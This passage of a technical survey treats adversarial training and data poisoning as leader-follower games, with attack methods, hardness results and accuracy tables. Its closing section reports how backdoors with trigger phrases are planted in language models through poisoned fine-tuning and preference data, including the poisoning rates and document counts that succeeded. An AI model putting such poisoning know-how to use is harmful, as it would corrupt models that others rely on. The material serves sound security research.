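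Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed in 2018 to replace the limit with a penalty that subtracts γ times the squared size of each perturbation from the attacker's payoff. Zhang and colleagues prove in the Newton paper that a stationary point of this game is a strict local minimax point if γ is large enough, the weights are a local minimum of the loss on the perturbed images, and a rank condition holds.

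The rank condition is a serious restriction. For at least one image, the matrix of mixed derivatives between weights and pixels must have full row rank, which is possible only if the image has at least as many pixel values as the network has weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while ResNet-18, a standard network for such images, has about 11 million weights. The proof would also work under the more plausible condition that all the images together supply enough independent directions, but a trained network may not meet that condition either.

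Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that cross-entropy is the wrong payoff for the attacker. The attacker's goal is misclassification, but the classification error jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no useful gradient, so researchers use cross-entropy instead, a smooth loss that is large when the correct class has low probability. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can safely minimise it, but an attacker who maximises an upper bound may not cause any misclassification.

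Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only the second causes a misclassification, but an attacker maximizing cross-entropy picks the first because its cross-entropy is higher, about 2.21 against 0.71.

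Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the margin instead, which is a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. The attack runs once for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. A positive margin means a misclassification, so an exact solution finds an adversarial example whenever there is one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is a non-zero-sum bilevel problem, like data poisoning.

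They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, allowing changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. Standard adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the standard model's accuracy fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training, while the new method's fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. The new method largely removed robust overfitting, the loss of robustness late in training, but it offers little gain to anyone who stops training at the best checkpoint. Under APGD, a stronger attack, the two methods' best checkpoints scored 44.4% and 44.3%.

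As an attack, the margin method came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, on nine leading models. It used 30 steps and no restarts, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. However, each step of the margin method covers nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, and the amount of computation grows with the number of classes.

Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that using cross-entropy for both players voids all guarantees of robustness. If the true worst-case cross-entropy on an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed change, so no attack can succeed. Their objection does apply where the loss is higher, and the standard model misclassified more than half of the attacked images. With the error rate as the payoff, the game is still zero-sum and the defender still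 leads, but the assumption that both players can use the same smooth substitute for the error rate fails.

### Hardness in the worst case

Even with a suitable payoff, finding a solution may take too long. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations to find a point where no allowed direction improves the objective by more than ε, to first order. The corresponding goal in a game is an approximate stationary point, where neither player has such a direction. This is a weaker requirement than finding a local minimax point or local saddle point, since all such points are stationary.

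Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete when the constraints link the players' choices. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. They also proved that any algorithm that only evaluates the payoff and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, or in the number of variables. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed PPAD-hardness even for bilinear payoffs when the players have different constraints.

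Neither result covered adversarial training, where the limit on the perturbation doesn't depend on the weights. In 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness for such separate constraints. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, then proved the exponential lower bound for that case, with every variable confined to the interval from 0 to 1. They started from the problem of finding a fixed point, for which an exponential lower bound has been known since 1989, and encoded it first as a circuit of logic gates and then as a smooth payoff. The new bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD, and it holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing time between evaluations.

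Therefore, no gradient method can be efficient on every smooth non-convex game, so a general guarantee for adversarial training would have to use a special property of network losses. The circuit payoffs are very different from an image classifier's loss, and training may well be easier. For example, the number of evaluations needed grows only polynomially if the follower's problem is concave and the constraints are separate. When the loss is smooth, a large enough penalty γ makes the attacker's problem concave, but it also favours small perturbations, so the defender makes the problem tractable by preparing for a weaker attacker.

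## What did the Stackelberg view add to research on data poisoning?

In 2022, Lu and colleagues set up a game in which the attacker adds training data and the defender trains on the mixture. The mathematics was not new. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had attacked support vector machines this way in 2012, by differentiating the conditions that a trained model satisfies. In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example changed slightly, and Muñoz-González and colleagues approximated the defender's response by following a few steps of its training. Lu and colleagues credit this work and accept that their problem is equivalent to the earlier bilevel one, but they prefer to call it a Stackelberg game because that makes the order of moves explicit. They added a solver that works on neural networks, and ran experiments that change the rules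 of the game one at a time.

### Where the attacker's gradient comes from

The poison affects the validation loss only through the weights, which is why plain GDA gives the attacker a zero gradient. Only the follower's response is left in the total gradient:

total gradient = −M H⁻¹ b

H is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights, M contains the mixed second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the poison and the weights, and b is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights.

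In the earlier example with 99 clean numbers and one poison number p, the training loss is the average squared error, so H = 2 and M = −2/100. Since w = p/100, the validation slope b is 2w = p/50. The formula then gives 0.02 × ½ × p/50 = p/5,000, the same slope as before.

For ResNet-18, H would have about 120 trillion entries, so Lu and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method, as the Newton-type algorithms do. The attacker needs only the vector v = H⁻¹b, which solves Hv = b. If H is positive definite, v is also the minimum of

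½ vᵀHv − bᵀv.

The method approaches this minimum step by step, and each step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Stopping after a limited number of steps gives an approximate v.

### What 3% of added data did

Lu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, splitting its 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into 42,000 for training and 18,000 for validation. A 3% poisoning budget therefore allowed 1,260 poisoned images. They trained a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones, leaving the labels unchanged. Using a network instead of adjusting images one by one means that a larger budget takes no extra running time. They then trained a new model on the clean and poisoned images together and measured its accuracy on separate test images.

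The table shows how much each attack lowers accuracy, in percentage points, and how long it takes to run, in hours. Label flipping adds images with wrong labels. The min-max attack is zero-sum, and its improved version also aims for bad weights chosen in advance. Back-gradient is the method of Muñoz-González and colleagues.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Neural network | Convolutional network |
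|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 (0 h) | 0.05 (0 h) | 0.01 (0 h) |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7 h) | −0.03 (13 h) | −0.42 (63 h) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 h) | 0.22 (73 h) | 0.06 (246 h) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) |
| Total gradient | 2.79 (1.1 h) | 1.50 (15 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

On logistic regression, the new attack only matches the best earlier one. It does better on the two networks, where the other attacks have little effect. Lu and colleagues describe it as at least ten times faster than earlier attacks. This is true of back-gradient but not of the others in general, and min-max was slightly faster than the new attack on all three models.

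On the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell by 4.29 points for a convolutional network and by 5.54 points for ResNet-18, from 94.95% to 89.41%. MetaPoison, a 2020 method designed for attacks on single images, took less time and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.05 points.

### Changing the rules of the game

If the game view is right, an attack that ignores the defender's response should fail. Lu and colleagues tested this by keeping the simulated defender at its clean weights throughout the attack. The accuracy drops shrank to 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the neural network, even though the attacker still used the total gradient to predict how the clean model would begin to respond. So the attacker has to update that prediction as the poison changes.

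The choice of payoff mattered too. When the attacker maximised the defender's training loss, which makes the game zero-sum, accuracy fell by 0.02 points for logistic regression but rose by 0.03 points for the neural network and 0.42 points for the convolutional network. This supports the objection that poison can be hard to fit yet do no harm on clean data. However, the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the two network figures are identical to those of the min-max attack and may come from the same runs. The min-max attack also used a zero-sum payoff but lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points, so the payoff can't fully explain the 0.02-point drop.

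Letting the defender lead reduced the drops to 2.56, 1.06 and 0.47 points. This result is harder to interpret, because a defender who had committed to fixed weights would lose nothing to poison that arrived later. The drops are above zero because the test always trains a fresh model on the mixture. The experiment therefore compares two ways of designing poison, and the attacker designs better poison by assuming that the defender will respond.

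Other results suggest that the attack doesn't reach the solution of the game. In theory, the defender, as the follower, should take many steps for each attacker step. But on logistic regression, taking 20 attacker steps for each defender step did more damage than the reverse (3.06 points against 2.79), though it took ten times as much computation. Poison designed against the convolutional network did 3.22 points of damage to logistic regression, more than poison designed against logistic regression itself, so the attack had not found the best poison for that model.

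The attack's strength also depends partly on where the search starts. The researchers first trained the poison-making network to reproduce clean images, and without that step the drops were only 0.26, 0.57 and 0.41 points.

Logistic regression is simple enough to allow stronger methods. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) keeps the bilevel game but treats it as a global optimisation problem, which means looking for the best attack overall, not just one that small changes can't improve.

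### How strong is the attack?

With a 3% poisoning budget, the attacks lowered accuracy by 1.11 to 5.54 points, about the size of the poisoned share. Lu and colleagues had hoped for a much larger drop. A modest amount of clean data gave a lot of protection in a related experiment, where they altered existing CIFAR-10 training images instead of adding new ones. ResNet-18 still reached 85.77% accuracy when 80% of its training images were altered, but only 16.65% when all of them were.

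Although the datasets are small, the attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. The attacker also needs a good model of the target. Poison designed against the simple neural network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only 0.13 points, though poison designed against the convolutional network worked on all three models.

Sever, a 2019 defence that Kamath helped develop, removes training examples whose gradients are outliers. It reduced the drops from 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points to 2.13, 1.32 and 0.98. Lu and colleagues call this a significant reduction, but about 88% of the drop on the networks remained. Two other defences, one based on influence functions and one on augmented data, reduced the drop on the networks even less.

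The formula for the total gradient also requires an invertible Hessian and a defender who has trained to an exact optimum. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, point out that people rarely train networks that far because it takes too much computation. Iterative solvers such as conjugate gradients are not guaranteed to converge if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. The direction the attacker computes for a network is therefore a heuristic, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

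Liao and colleagues replace the Hessian with KFAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer separately using two small matrices. For a layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs, the exact Hessian would have about 378 billion entries, while the two small matrices have about 1.2 million together. KFAC has no negative eigenvalues and takes little compute to invert, but it ignores interactions between layers. In their tests on several bilevel problems, it balanced speed and accuracy better than conjugate gradients, and they scaled it to the language model BERT.

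### Choosing the damage first

By 2023 the three authors had found a stronger attack that doesn't need the bilevel solver. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, begin with bad weights w, which they get by damaging a trained model directly. They then look for poison that would make training stop at w. This requires the slope of the loss on the mixture to be zero there:

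g(T) + ε g(P) = 0

Here g(T) and g(P) are the average slopes at w on the clean and poisoned data, and ε is the size of the poison relative to the clean data. Because w is fixed, the attacker can make the left side as small as possible without predicting the result of training. The method, Gradient Canceling, refines an earlier attack by Koh and colleagues. The equation is the condition for the defender's best response. The attacker still leads, but now chooses that response first and works back to the data.

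The table compares the accuracy drops at 3%. Clipping keeps the poisoned inputs within the range of the clean data. This makes the comparison fairer, because the 2022 attack's poison for the networks looked like clean images.

| Model | Total gradient (2022) | Gradient Canceling | With clipping | With clipping, after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.97 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
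| Neural network, MNIST | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | not reported | not reported |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | not reported | not reported |

On MNIST, even with clipping and against the Sever defence, Gradient Canceling did more damage than the 2022 attack did against no defence. The small accuracy drops in 2022 were therefore partly due to weak optimisation, and they made the networks look more robust than they were.

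The equation also limits what poison can achieve. Take logistic regression with two classes, and multiply the equation by w. A poisoned example then contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ), where t is its margin, which is positive when w classifies the example correctly. This is never below about −0.278, however extreme the example, so the poison can cancel the clean slope only if

ε ≥ w·g(T) / 0.278.

A toy dataset in the paper illustrates this. It has three clean examples, two positive and one negative, and logistic regression gives each a 2/3 probability of being positive. Doubling the weights would raise that probability to 4/5. According to the formula, an attacker would need poison equal to about 66% of the clean data, or 1.99 examples, to do this. Adding two positive examples at the same point as the negative one is enough, since four out of five examples are then positive.

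Regression with squared error has no such threshold, because an example's slope can grow without limit as the example moves farther away. In the case with 99 clean numbers, a single poison number can move the average anywhere.

Poisoning below the threshold in the 2023 result can still do damage, although it cannot produce the exact target weights. Yiwei Lu writes on a personal publication page that no attack succeeds below the threshold, which is true only if success means reaching those weights. For logistic regression on MNIST, the threshold was 115% of the clean data, yet poisoning at 3% lowered accuracy by 22.97 points. Halving the target weights changes none of a linear model's predictions, but it lowered the threshold to 54% and increased the accuracy loss at 3% to 44.11 points. For neural networks, meeting the threshold is only a necessary condition for reaching the target weights.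 The thresholds reported for ten-class problems use the two-class formula, which predicted the results better but gives values about four times higher than the proven bound.

### Single images and language models

Yu and several of the same co-authors have also studied targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants one chosen test image to receive a particular wrong label. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, first titled *Not All Samples Are Equal*), Xu, Zhang and colleagues also write this as a bilevel problem, but ask which images are hard to attack. With a 1% budget, an existing attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. It succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the pairs of image and wrong label, but less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

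They found that an image is harder to attack when clean models classify it correctly more consistently during training. For planes, attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on the least consistently classified images and 47.28% on the most consistently classified. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which they attribute to having too few images per class. They also reused the 2023 threshold to predict which wrong label would be hardest to induce. The results were in the predicted direction for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but the differences were small compared with the variation between images.

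Kamath and Yiwei Lu, but not Yu, co-wrote the newest paper in this line, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It studies language models trained first on example answers and then on human preferences between answers. The attackers try to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, clean preference training with DPO removed the effect of first-stage poison, even when it made up 4% of the refusal examples. Attacks that poisoned only the preference data, at a rate of 1.5%, succeeded 92.8% of the time, and those that poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data succeeded 100% of the time. With PPO, another preference method, poisoning either stage alone failed, but poisoning both worked on larger models.

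Sanderson and colleagues allow for several attackers, but they don't solve a game and leave a Stackelberg analysis to future work. In their setup, the trainer follows a fixed procedure, and the attackers poison randomly chosen examples. Comparing the budgets also requires care because the percentages refer to different datasets. In the first stage, 0.5% is only about 23 examples.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Stating the attacker's budget as a share of the training data can therefore make backdoors look harder to plant as datasets grow, even though the attacker needs about the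 same number of documents. The result doesn't show that a fixed number of documents would also lower a model's overall accuracy.
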